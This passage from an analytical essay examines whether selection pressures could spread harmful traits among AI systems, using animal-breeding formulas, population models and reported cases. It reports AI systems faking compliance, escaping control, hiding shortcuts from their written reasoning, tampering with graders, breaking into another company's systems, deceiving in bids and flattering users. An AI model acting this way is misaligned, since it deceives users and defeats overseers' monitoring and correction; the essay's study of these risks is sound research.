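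The measure that follows most directly from the selection account is a lineage record, a kind of pedigree for AI systems. Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep such records, and they include much more than a model's weights. The records would cover:

- the standing instructions, memories and tools that an agent uses
- adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, and mergers of one model with another
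- the reward models that score a system's outputs during training
- the settings under which a company deploys the system

They would also require independent logs of risky actions, shutdown tests agreed in advance, and, for each variant of an agent, a digital signature that the developer can revoke. The list is broad because an inspector who recorded only official releases would miss the changes an agent makes to itself while running. Rana and Singh cite a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run.

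If investigators found a hidden fault in one model, lineage records would show which later systems might have inherited it. The records would also give researchers the successor counts that the Price equation requires.

Keeping records doesn't stop a trait from spreading, though, unless the developer acts on them, perhaps by retiring a popular model. A lab in a race has the same reason to neglect its records as to skip its tests. Regulators would probably need fines or licences to enforce record-keeping, so the remedy from the selection account depends on the remedy from the race argument. Records also can't reveal a trait that nobody thinks to test for.

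## Whether people can select against unwanted traits

Lineage records can show where a harmful trait has spread, but someone still has to remove it. People who see AI as domesticated expect developers and regulators to do this, as breeders did with aggressive dogs. But breeders have often changed their animals in ways they didn't intend.

Darwin gave much weight to this unconscious selection, which he distinguished from methodical selection. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, write that he returned to the distinction in 1868. When people preserve a trait they care about, they also preserve others that happen to come with it, useful or not, and over generations these can make one breed quite unlike another. On their reading of Darwin, unconscious selection may therefore have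 changed domestic species more than methodical selection did. Darwin also writes, in a passage from *On the Origin of Species* that Boudry and Friederich quote, that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", while nature acts on every internal organ.

An unwanted trait can thus survive because it accompanies a wanted one, or because the breeder can't see it. Both problems arise with AI.

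### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues contrast farm animals, which people bred for milk or meat, with AI systems, which developers select for intelligence. The contrast depends on how each trait affects control. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains their argument, the traits breeders selected did not affect breeders' ability to control reproduction. A cow that gives more milk is no better at choosing her own mate, but a more intelligent AI system may be better at deceiving the people in charge of it and escaping their control. In their July reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues call this a trade-off between utility and controllability.

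The contrast is slightly oversimplified. Shepherds bred dogs that were clever enough to manage a flock and obedient enough to stop when told, so intelligence and control can evidently improve together if the breeder selects for both. The argument holds only if the two conflict strongly enough to matter.

### The correlated response

Animal breeders have a formula for this situation. When they select on one trait, x, a second trait, y, may change as well, which they call a correlated response. The geneticist Walsh (2018), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, gives its size as:

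R = i × h_x × h_y × r × σ_y

- R is the change in the average of y from one generation to the next.
- i is the intensity of selection, meaning how far the chosen parents exceed the average in x, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread around an average).
- h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two heritabilities. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that parents pass on to offspring.
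- r is the genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the inherited parts of the two traits go together.
- σ_y is the standard deviation of y.

The formula combines two steps. Selection raises x by i × h_x² × σ_x, where σ_x is the standard deviation of x. Each unit of inherited gain in x then changes the inherited part of y by r × (h_y σ_y)/(h_x σ_x). Multiplying the two expressions and cancelling σ_x and one h_x gives the formula.

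Suppose developers rank their models by intelligence and build the next generation on the top fifth. If intelligence follows the usual bell curve, i is 1.4, according to the table in Walsh (2018), in *Short-Term Selection Response*. Suppose also that intelligence and controllability each have a heritability of 0.49, whose square root is 0.7, and that the correlation between them is −0.3. Then:

R = 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 × (−0.3) × σ_y ≈ −0.2σ_y

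Average controllability falls by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation, while intelligence rises by about 0.7. After five generations controllability is a full standard deviation lower. If one model in 44 was too uncontrollable to shut down reliably at the start, about one in six would be by then. (Breeders' predictions of this kind usually hold for five to ten generations, according to Walsh.)

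A correlation of −0.3 is realistic for cattle. ICBF (2015), the Irish cattle-breeding federation, reports this figure for milk yield and the percentage of fat in the milk, so when a bull's daughters give a lot of milk, that milk is often lower in fat. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI, and even its sign is uncertain, because a more intelligent model may also understand its instructions better and follow them more reliably.

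Comparing today's models wouldn't be enough to measure it. If the more intelligent ones are harder to control, the cause may be something their successors won't inherit, such as how a company has deployed them. Walsh shows that even when two traits go together in the parents, selecting on one can leave the other unchanged in the offspring, or even move it in the opposite direction.

The cause of the correlation matters too. In animals, the same genes may affect both traits, or different genes may happen to occur together. In the second case, the link weakens as reproduction reshuffles the genes. Traits in AI could be linked in either way. If the same skill at getting round obstacles makes a model both useful and hard to stop, the link will probably last. If the labs with the most intelligent models happen to be careless, the link could disappear once a careful lab adopts their methods.

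Selecting for one trait also changes the traits correlated with it. Breeders call this a correlated response, and it is their version of hitchhiking. It means that controllability could decline even if every developer preferred controllable models, because selection for another trait could reduce it. The race argument lacks this explanation, since a payoff table for labs doesn't include r, the correlation between traits. But the idea comes from animal breeding, where people fully control reproduction, so it doesn't require AI to be feral, and those who call AI domesticated can accept all of it.

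### Selecting for both traits

Dairy farmers needn't put up with thinner milk, because they can select for yield and fat together. In the AI example, developers could rank their models by a combined score that gives controllability 30 percent of the weight of intelligence. By the version of the formula that Walsh gives for several traits, controllability would then stay constant. Intelligence would rise by 0.62 standard deviations a generation instead of 0.69, a loss of about 9 percent. With a correlation of −0.8, controllability would need 80 percent of the weight, and about 64 percent of the gain in intelligence would disappear. (The loss is roughly the square of the correlation, if the two heritabilities are equal and the traits have no connection apart from the inherited one.)

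Giving controllability some weight may not be enough. One of Walsh's exercises uses real estimates of how soybean traits vary together, with selection for yield and against oil and protein. Oil falls, but protein rises by about 12 units in the next generation because it is closely tied to yield. In the same way, a developer could select against deception and still see it increase.

This limits an optimistic argument based on incentives. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are pessimistic about AI, wrote that there would be strong selection pressure to design systems that are not indifferent to humanity. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that if incentives work against indifference, one would expect them to work much more strongly against a desire to destroy humanity. That is a good reason to expect some selection in the right direction. But the soybeans show that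 such selection can still produce the wrong result, and the incentive is weaker for faults that a customer may never notice, such as a mild tendency to resist correction.

### Imperfect culling

All of this assumes that developers can measure controllability. If their measurements miss some of the least controllable systems, removing only the ones they detect can make the problem worse, just as a pesticide can worsen an infestation by leaving resistant pests to multiply.

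*The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides* compares how strongly poisons, sterilising treatments and contraceptives that only reduce fertility select for resistant rats. Poisons and sterilising treatments can impose very strong selection, which helps to explain why resistance evolves so quickly. Suppose 1 percent of rats resist both a poison and a contraceptive. If the poison kills all the others, every surviving rat is resistant. If the contraceptive halves the fertility of the others, the resistant share rises only to about 2 percent in the next generation, though far more rats remain.

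Müller and colleagues expect imperfect control of AI to select for escape in the same way, so they want central human control over AI's reproduction to be what the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research calls "absolute and complete".

The comparison with pests leaves something out. A rat can't satisfy the farmer by behaving well, so its only way to leave offspring is to survive the poison. An AI system can also get itself copied by doing what people want. Lo and Zhao include this possibility in a model with four types of system:

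- Self-directed systems put all their resources into being copied.
- Compliant systems help people, which costs them some copies.
- Display systems pay to look compliant but are not.
- Escape systems pay to copy themselves where people have no control.

People restrict the copying of any system they judge to be self-directed, but they sometimes judge wrongly. In Lo and Zhao's example, they misjudge 10 percent of self-directed systems and 10 percent of compliant ones. Compliance reduces a system's copies by 10 percent, display by 15 percent and escape by 20 percent. The table shows how fast each type multiplies, where 1 is the rate of an unrestricted self-directed system.

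| Share of copies lost as a penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Below that range it is more profitable to ignore people. Above it, compliant systems lose so much when people misjudge them that paying to look compliant becomes the better strategy. If c is the cost of compliance, d the cost of display or escape, whichever is cheaper, and ε the error rate, the limits are:

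c/(1 − 2ε + cε) < penalty < (d − c)/(ε(1 − c))

The claim that imperfect control must favour escape is therefore too strong. It holds if escape or display burdens a system less than compliance does, because the upper limit on the penalty is then negative and no penalty works. Otherwise, imperfect control can succeed if the penalty is moderate. Better tests help more than harsher penalties. If people misjudged 5 percent of systems instead of 10, the upper limit would rise above 100 percent, and even a total ban on copying systems that failed the test would favour compliance.

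Müller and colleagues have a better case for complete control if people might one day stop exercising it. Suppose compliant systems leave 5 percent fewer copies per generation than self-directed ones, and people remove the penalties on self-direction without otherwise rewarding compliance. After 50 generations, the ratio of compliant to self-directed systems would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value. An earlier cull that missed a few self-directed systems would only have delayed their takeover, while one that removed them all would have prevented it until a new one arose.

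### Lessons from aircraft and reactors

Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to argue that people can make a dangerous technology safer even under fierce competition. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers choose airlines they trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. National and international regulation and better engineering also made flying safer. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Some analysts now consider its regulation excessive.

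These cases refute the general claim that competition always makes technologies more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich don't take them as proof that AI will also become safer, and they attribute the improvement to strict standards, liability laws and customers who want safety. In aviation, selecting for commercial success also selects for safety, because a crash is public and passengers are among its victims. But a chatbot that slightly misleads its users may lose no customers. Even car buyers could not select against the Ford Pinto's fault when they didn't know about it.

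Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two differences between AI and these older technologies. One is that AI has far more uses, so it could do harm in many unrelated ways, some of which nobody has thought of. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known ways for a reactor to fail, such as a loss of coolant that melts the core, and can trace step by step how each might come about. Boudry and Friederich reply that wide use will also bring many kinds of tests and rules, so that many people with some foresight will be selecting at once. More tests do help, but only if at least one of them checks for the unwanted trait.

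The other difference is that engineers understand aircraft and reactors but often can't explain why an AI model behaves as it does. Developers therefore have to judge models by their behaviour, as breeders did before genetics. Boudry and Friederich add that even modern plant breeders sometimes bombard seeds with radiation and keep whichever mutants turn out well. Boudry concedes that judging AI systems this way is "not without risk". The risk depends on how rare a fault is and how widely people use the system. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses has only about a 10 percent chance of showing up in 10,000 tests. If ten million people use the system once a day, the fault will appear about a hundred times a day.

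### What developers managed in 2026

AI companies sometimes reject a model because of its behaviour. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. This is an example of domestication during a race. OpenAI also acted earlier than in 2025, when it withdrew an overly flattering model only after releasing it.

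Shelving the model did not necessarily stop these traits from spreading. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If OpenAI reused the shelved model's weights or training data, Astra may have inherited some of the same tendencies. It would have been less likely to inherit them if it was built from an earlier version.

Developers can also change a model instead of rejecting it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but not on separate audits.

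That last finding resembles Lo and Zhao's display systems, which satisfy the evaluation without becoming what the evaluator wants. On the first test alone, both methods appeared to work. The researchers found the difference because they kept other tests out of the training, which any developer can do.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar case at Google. A training run meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts also, by mistake, penalised the reasoning that the model wrote down as it worked. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but this did not mean that it took fewer of them. The share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

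The accident concerned a single model in training, so it is not evidence of selection among AI systems. But it shows that penalizing visible signs of a fault can hide the fault. The damage would be greater if developers then chose which models to build on by reading their reasoning. Lo and Zhao cite a worse case from a 2026 test of AI abilities at OpenAI. Much of what about 1,200 AI agents did was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

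Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found some methods that carried over to new situations and one that did not. Together, the two sources suggest that developers can remove a trait more reliably from the situations they test than from those they don't. Selection could still build up traits that appear only in untested situations.

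### Three state laws

Regulation could strengthen selection against bad traits if it made them costly. Three American states have passed laws on the largest AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes New York's law and compares it with California's. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the audits that Illinois requires.

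| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | What it rewards in a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | Having a plan and admitting failures |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Having a plan and admitting failures quickly |
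| **Illinois, SB 315** | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Being able to satisfy an outside auditor |

These duties apply to developers regardless of which traits their models have. A company that published its framework and had no reportable incidents could meet them even as its models became steadily more flattering. The laws do select against spectacular failures, because companies dislike having to report them, but they select much more weakly against a trait that does a little harm to many people.

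Reporting duties can also discourage developers from investigating failures, since a developer that doesn't investigate has less to report. California's whistleblower protections and the Illinois audits counter this by making it more likely that someone will find and disclose a problem. In Lo and Zhao's terms, they reduce the error rate, which may do more good than raising the penalty. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue because the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

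None of this comes close to the control over copying that Müller and colleagues want. The three laws mainly address the race argument, by making it harder for a developer to neglect safety without anyone noticing. They could help with selection indirectly if frameworks and audits covered the traits that models pass on to their successors.

### Whether competition undoes restraint

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that dangerous AI capabilities would arrive two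 to three days later, or one day later for every two to three weeks of delay.

The delay therefore does very little to slow the race, as one would expect from the race argument, since rivals are free to carry on. But a company can improve its own models without slowing its rivals. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to find and remove a harmful trait, its next model will be better, and so will any later models that inherit the improvement. The two to three days measure how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not the traits of the systems that have them.

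Competition could still undo the improvement if customers moved to a less careful company, whose models would then have more successors. The likelihood of this depends partly on how much careful selection slows a company down, which in turn depends on the unmeasured correlation between intelligence and controllability. If the correlation is −0.3, a company that keeps controllability constant will be slightly less than one generation behind a careless rival after ten generations. Many customers might not notice, and some would pay for the extra reliability. If the correlation is −0.8, the careful company will be more than six generations behind, and it could probably keep its customers only if its rivals had to be equally careful.

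## Whether there are enough generations for selection to matter

Most of the effects that the selection account predicts, including a slow decline in controllability, need several generations to become serious. Critics can doubt that AI will go through enough generations. Natural selection usually takes thousands of years to change a species noticeably, while modern AI is a few years old. The race might also end in a victory, a treaty or a disaster before selection has had much effect.

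Hendrycks replies that what matters is "not absolute time, but the number of generations that pass". A human generation takes decades, while software can change as fast as the hardware allows. He thinks this could eventually mean hundreds or thousands of modifications an hour, so millions or billions of AI generations might pass in a human lifetime. He points to web browsers, which developed from simple viewers of static pages into today's programs within a few decades.

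He also expects anyone who calls natural selection negligible to rule out fast adaptation, variety and strong competition. That asks too much, because if only ten generations pass, a trait with a small advantage won't become much more common through selection, however many systems compete.

### How long a takeover takes

Suppose one variant has an advantage s, meaning that it leaves 1 + s successors for every one that a rival leaves. If x is the variant's share of the population, the ratio x/(1 − x) grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. To go from 1 percent to 99 percent, the ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, which is a factor of 9,801. The number of generations this takes is:

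t = ln(9801)/ln(1 + s)

A takeover needs about 23 generations with an advantage of 0.5, about 96 with an advantage of 0.1, and more than 900 with an advantage of 0.01.

Twenty-three generations take more than seven years at one model release every four months, but about three weeks at one revision a day. A three-year race would allow nine releases, enough for a trait with a 50 percent advantage to rise from 1 percent to 28 percent, while a trait with a 10 percent advantage would reach only 2.3 percent. With daily revisions, both traits would take over within the first hundred days. The worry that the race will end too soon for selection to matter is therefore reasonable for major releases but weak for systems that change every day.

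The formula assumes that successors always inherit the trait. Suppose instead that retraining removes it from a fraction u of the variant's copies in each generation. A rare trait can then spread only if:

(1 + s)(1 − u) > 1

A trait with a 50 percent advantage persists only if retraining misses more than two thirds of its copies. With a 10 percent advantage, retraining must miss more than about 91 percent. If it misses fewer, the trait dies out, and shorter generations make that happen sooner. If it misses more, the trait may still not take over. For example, a trait with a 50 percent advantage levels off at 70 percent of the population if retraining removes it from a tenth of its copies each generation. Hendrycks's reply therefore needs a further premise, because fast generations also speed up correction.

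Nobody has measured s or u for a hidden trait across the AI industry. Müller and colleagues recommend "restrained confidence" in any claim about timing, because AI development is not transparent and progress may speed up further progress. Their advice is sensible, but it applies equally to their own warning that evolvable AI may emerge soon.

### What counts as a generation

The most visible candidate for a generation is the release of a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023 and had reached Claude Opus 4.8 by June 2026. Judging by version numbers, that is about a dozen releases, or one every three or four months. Over twelve generations, a trait with a 10 percent advantage would rise from 1 percent of the population to 3 percent, and a trait with a 50 percent advantage would rise from 1 percent to 57 percent.

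These percentages make little sense for a handful of leading labs, because a trait can't start at 1 percent in a population of five. Luck also matters more in small populations. The Moran process is a standard model in which a copy of one member replaces another at each step. In this model, a trait that starts in one of five systems and has no effect on copying still has a 20 percent chance of spreading to all five. A 10 percent copying advantage raises that chance only to 24 percent. However, labs compare many unreleased versions before they choose one, which adds rounds of selection that outsiders can't count.

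Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model through further training, can produce a new generation much sooner. Anyone with the weights of an open model can do it, and researchers have begun to trace the resulting families of models on the platform Hugging Face. But a large family may span few generations. If ten thousand people each fine-tune the same model, they produce only one generation. Traits accumulate only when people fine-tune models that were already fine-tuned, and a family may end when its users switch to a better base model.

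The fastest changes happen in the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. Karten, in *Continual Harness*, describes an agent whose model weights stay fixed while it edits four other things:

- its instructions, including its current strategy
- its memory of facts and guesses, each with a confidence rating
- its skills, which are short programs that it can run again
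- its helper agents for particular subtasks

A separate model call rereads the record so far and rewrites all four without restarting the agent. This happens at regular intervals and whenever the agent finishes a level or loses a game. On 25 games whose rules the agent had to work out, 62 percent of its actions came from saved skills. It scored 20.54 percent and cost $774. A rival harness using the same model scored 8.25 percent and cost $5,674, partly because it kept writing useful programs and throwing them away.

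Keeping what works evidently helps, but it is doubtful that these rewrites count as generations. A single agent changes over time, with no competing versions to select from, so the process is closer to learning within one lifetime. The agent also began each game with no prior knowledge of it. Later agents would inherit its discoveries only if someone copied them.

*Self-Harness* (2026) describes something closer to selection. Its system proposes edits to a harness, tests them and keeps only those that pass. With the model GLM-5, performance rose from 46.1 to 57.0 percent. With another model, MiniMax M2.5, the final harness for one benchmark retained three edits, so changes had accumulated over at most three steps. The accepted edits were also specific to the model and the task, which would limit their spread to other systems.

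Designers can make this process more open-ended. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes some systems that may edit only the harness that performs the task, which keeps the search predictable, and others that may also rewrite the program that proposes the edits. Rewriting that program takes more computing power but can lead to better ways of searching, so early generations could make later ones faster.

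The table applies the takeover formula to three kinds of generation. The lengths are round assumptions, and inheritance is exact.

| One generation | Assumed length | Takeover with a 10% advantage | Takeover with a 50% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier release** | Four months | 32 years | 7.6 years |
| **Fine-tuned copy of a copy** | Two weeks | 3.7 years | 10 months |
| **Tested revision of a harness** | One day | 3 months | 3 weeks |

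At present, selection by users is largely unconscious, but it is slow because it acts through frontier releases. Harness revisions are selected faster, but by tests that people have chosen. Selfish traits would have a better chance of spreading if agents automatically kept whichever revisions brought in the most customers and nobody read the revisions. A company could build such a product without a major technical advance.

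### Sorting old traits and building new ones

The takeover formula starts with a trait that 1 percent of the population already has. Selection can quickly make an existing trait more common, but a complex new trait takes much longer to build because many changes have to arise and accumulate.

A breeding experiment with foxes shows how fast selection can work. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, Siberia. His team first excluded fearful and aggressive animals and later selected for friendliness. According to *Human Social Evolution*, they bred roughly the tamest 10 percent of each generation. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, reported in 1999 that 18 percent of pups were in the tamest class by the tenth generation, 35 percent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent by then. Foxes in this class sought out people and behaved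 much like puppies.

Belyaev's foxes came from fur farms, where their ancestors had lived in captivity for about 50 years, and a few of the founders were already less aggressive and more curious than the rest. *Being a Dog* makes a stronger claim, that people had selected the farmed population for docility over more than 50 generations. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* points out that the rapid response in the first ten generations strongly suggests the founders already carried the relevant genetic differences, which means Belyaev's team was sorting existing variation.

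Trut's figures also help in judging what advantage to assume in the takeover formula. Between the tenth and twentieth generations, the ratio of the tamest foxes to the others rose by a factor of about 2.5, or 9 percent a generation, so even this severe selection had about the same effect as an advantage of 0.09. The comparison is rough, because many genes influence tameness and foxes inherit it only in part. An AI trait that copies inherit exactly could spread faster under the same pressure, but a 50 percent advantage per generation is a lot to assume.

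The fox-breeding experiment supports both sides of the argument about AI. Ten generations can be enough for a large change in behaviour, and AI developers who release a model every four months would reach ten generations in little more than three years. But the breeders selected for that change deliberately, and developers who can recognise an unwanted trait could remove it just as quickly. The foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts, which the breeders had not planned, and *Evolution of the sheep coat* reports that more than half of the foxes showed the traits of domestication after 50 years.

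Building a new ability takes longer. Suppose it requires 20 changes, each with a 10 percent advantage, and each must spread before the next becomes useful. Selection would need about 1,900 generations, or more than 600 years at the pace of frontier releases and a little over five years with daily revisions. Waiting for each change to arise would add to this, though the total would be shorter if some changes could spread at the same time.

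Boudry relies on this difference. He argues that a desire for self-preservation or dominance does not simply come with intelligence. Someone must program it, or it must arise from "thousands of generations of blind selection". For decades, developers have selected chess programs for strength. The programs now far surpass the best human players but are no harder to control.

Frontier models are released far too slowly for selection to build such a desire from nothing. But Boudry, like Drexler, traces such behaviour in language models to the human writing they learn from. If they are right, the models already contain patterns of deception that selection could act on, just as the foxes already varied in tameness. The chess programs are a poor guide here because playing chess gave them no practice in manipulating people.

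How much time selection needs depends on the trait. Flattery, overconfidence and pleading not to be switched off all occur in human writing, so selection would only have to make them more common. Selection would probably have to build a lasting strategy for evading human control, unless a capable model could work one out for itself. In that case, the model's intelligence would explain the strategy better than selection would. Even flattery would originate in the training data, and selection would explain only why it became common.

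### Speed and Darwinian evolution

Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve faster than living things for reasons other than short generations. An AI system can pass on its acquired skills in full, while an animal's genes don't carry what it has learned. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that AI systems can also improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. They think borrowed improvements and large designed leaps make AI less Darwinian, whether the changes come from human engineers or self-improving AI systems.

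Both sides can be right, because one is describing how fast AI systems change and the other how much of that change is due to selection. In the Price equation, inherited learning and deliberate design belong to the transmission term. Suppose they raise some trait by 0.10 in each generation, while selection raises it by 0.02. The trait rises by 0.12, six times as fast as under selection alone, but selection accounts for only a sixth of the rise. Such rapid change could be very dangerous and still provide little support for the selection account.

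Learning can make selection faster, however. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, which says that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation in a population. If two equally common agents leave 1 and 1.5 copies on average, one round of exact copying raises average fitness from 1.25 to 1.30. If the better agent had learned enough to leave 2 copies, the average would rise from 1.50 to about 1.67, an increase more than three times as large. But this works only while agents learn different things. If they all discover the same best method, learning removes the differences that selection acts on.

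Borrowed components can spread faster than any lineage. If developers add a popular memory tool to half of the systems that lack it each month, the tool goes from 1 percent to 99 percent of systems in about seven months, even if no system has a successor. The developers' incentives explain why they adopt the tool. A hidden flaw in the tool would spread just as fast, but it would be hitchhiking, because developers would have adopted the tool without the flaw too.

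### Whether design outruns selection

Engineers sometimes dismiss evolution as a dumb and slow algorithm. Gradient descent improves a model much more efficiently than random mutation would, and a highly intelligent AI could presumably find an even better method.

Boudry and Friederich place this objection in a longer history. Aircraft designers learn partly by trial and error, but their knowledge of physics lets them rule out many bad designs in advance. Languages and legal systems once grew with little planning, but people now codify and revise them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this change the "de-Darwinizing" of culture. In rich countries, lower birth rates and infant mortality have also weakened natural selection on humans. Boudry and Friederich tentatively expect natural selection to keep mattering less as intelligence increases.

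Boudry notes that evolutionary methods often beat deliberate design on problems with too many possible combinations to search, which fits the biologist Leslie Orgel's second rule, "Evolution is cleverer than you are." But engineers who use such methods are practising domestication, and their success gives no reason to think that selection will escape their control.

Some supporters of the selection account reply that the engineers wrongly treat evolution as software they could replace with something better. Code that leads people or machines to make more of it will spread, whether it came from random mutation, gradient descent or careful planning. On this view, learning contributes to selection by producing better variants than chance would, and code can cross the world in seconds, so its evolution need not be dumb or slow. Even a single AI that had defeated every rival would consist of many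 components, some of which could spread at the expense of others.

This is a good answer to the claim that clever design eliminates selection, but it doesn't show that selection will be strong. Selection could be impossible to stop and still have little effect. If each redesign removed a trait from three quarters of the copies that would have inherited it, a rare trait could spread only if systems with it left more than four times as many successors as their rivals. Few hidden traits are likely to give such a large advantage. Traits that come from reused training data would be harder to remove by redesign.

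## Whether traits spread that no one chose

The selection account can add the most if AI systems acquire harmful traits that nobody intended. Researchers have found several such traits since 2024. But unintended traits can also become common without selection, so their existence alone is not evidence of it.

### Three causes of value drift

Value drift is a gradual change, from any cause, in the values that a lineage acts on. It can happen by chance, if developers build on a flattering model for reasons unrelated to flattery and nothing offsets this. It can happen through selection among rival systems, if a model has more successors because it flatters. It can also be a side effect of training, as when a developer trains one model to please customers and the model also becomes less truthful.

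An experimenter can tell chance, selection and side effects of training apart. If chance causes the rise in flattery, flattery will rise in some runs of the experiment and fall in others. If selection causes it, the rise will disappear once the experimenter picks the parents of each generation at random. If it is a side effect of training, it will remain under random picking and will also appear in a model that has no rivals or successors. In the Price equation, side effects of training belong to the transmission term, while selection and chance both appear in the selection term, so a single run isn't enough to tell those two apart.

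### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to succeed in three simulated markets, where they wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for election candidates, or social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions for each item, and GPT-4o mini played 20 people who said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

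The table shows the results of the second method. A trained model no better than its original would win 50 percent of comparisons. The last two columns give the share of texts in which GPT-4o found misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other two markets).

| Market and model | Wins against the untrained model | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
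| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and found increases in nine of ten combinations of model and harm, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Rates of deception mostly stayed low. Qwen's disinformation rose by 188.6 percent, the paper's most striking figure, but this was an increase from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

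Deception and success did not always rise together. Llama won more comparisons on social media while spreading less disinformation. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, yet it won only 50.08 percent of comparisons, so the extra deception gained it almost nothing. That deception looks like a side effect of training. The audience selected messages rather than models, and no model had a successor that could inherit its traits.

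In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". Their AI agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, and a client agent chose a winner without knowing the bidders' real abilities. After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When GPT-5 was told neither to deceive nor to be honest, the share of bids it won rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns that contained a deception rose from 64 to 78 percent.

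A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers playing any other strategy would do worse and die out. Testing for this requires a population in which some agents leave more successors than others. These agents each revised their instructions once and had no successors. Their notes show that they often deceived on purpose (Gemini 2.5 Pro decided to do so in 80 percent of turns). The agents, not their developers, chose the deception, so the result is evidence about what a capable agent learns under competition.

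### The flattery that users approved

Training on user approval had a similar side effect in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to the GPT-4o model added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

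Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the users.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

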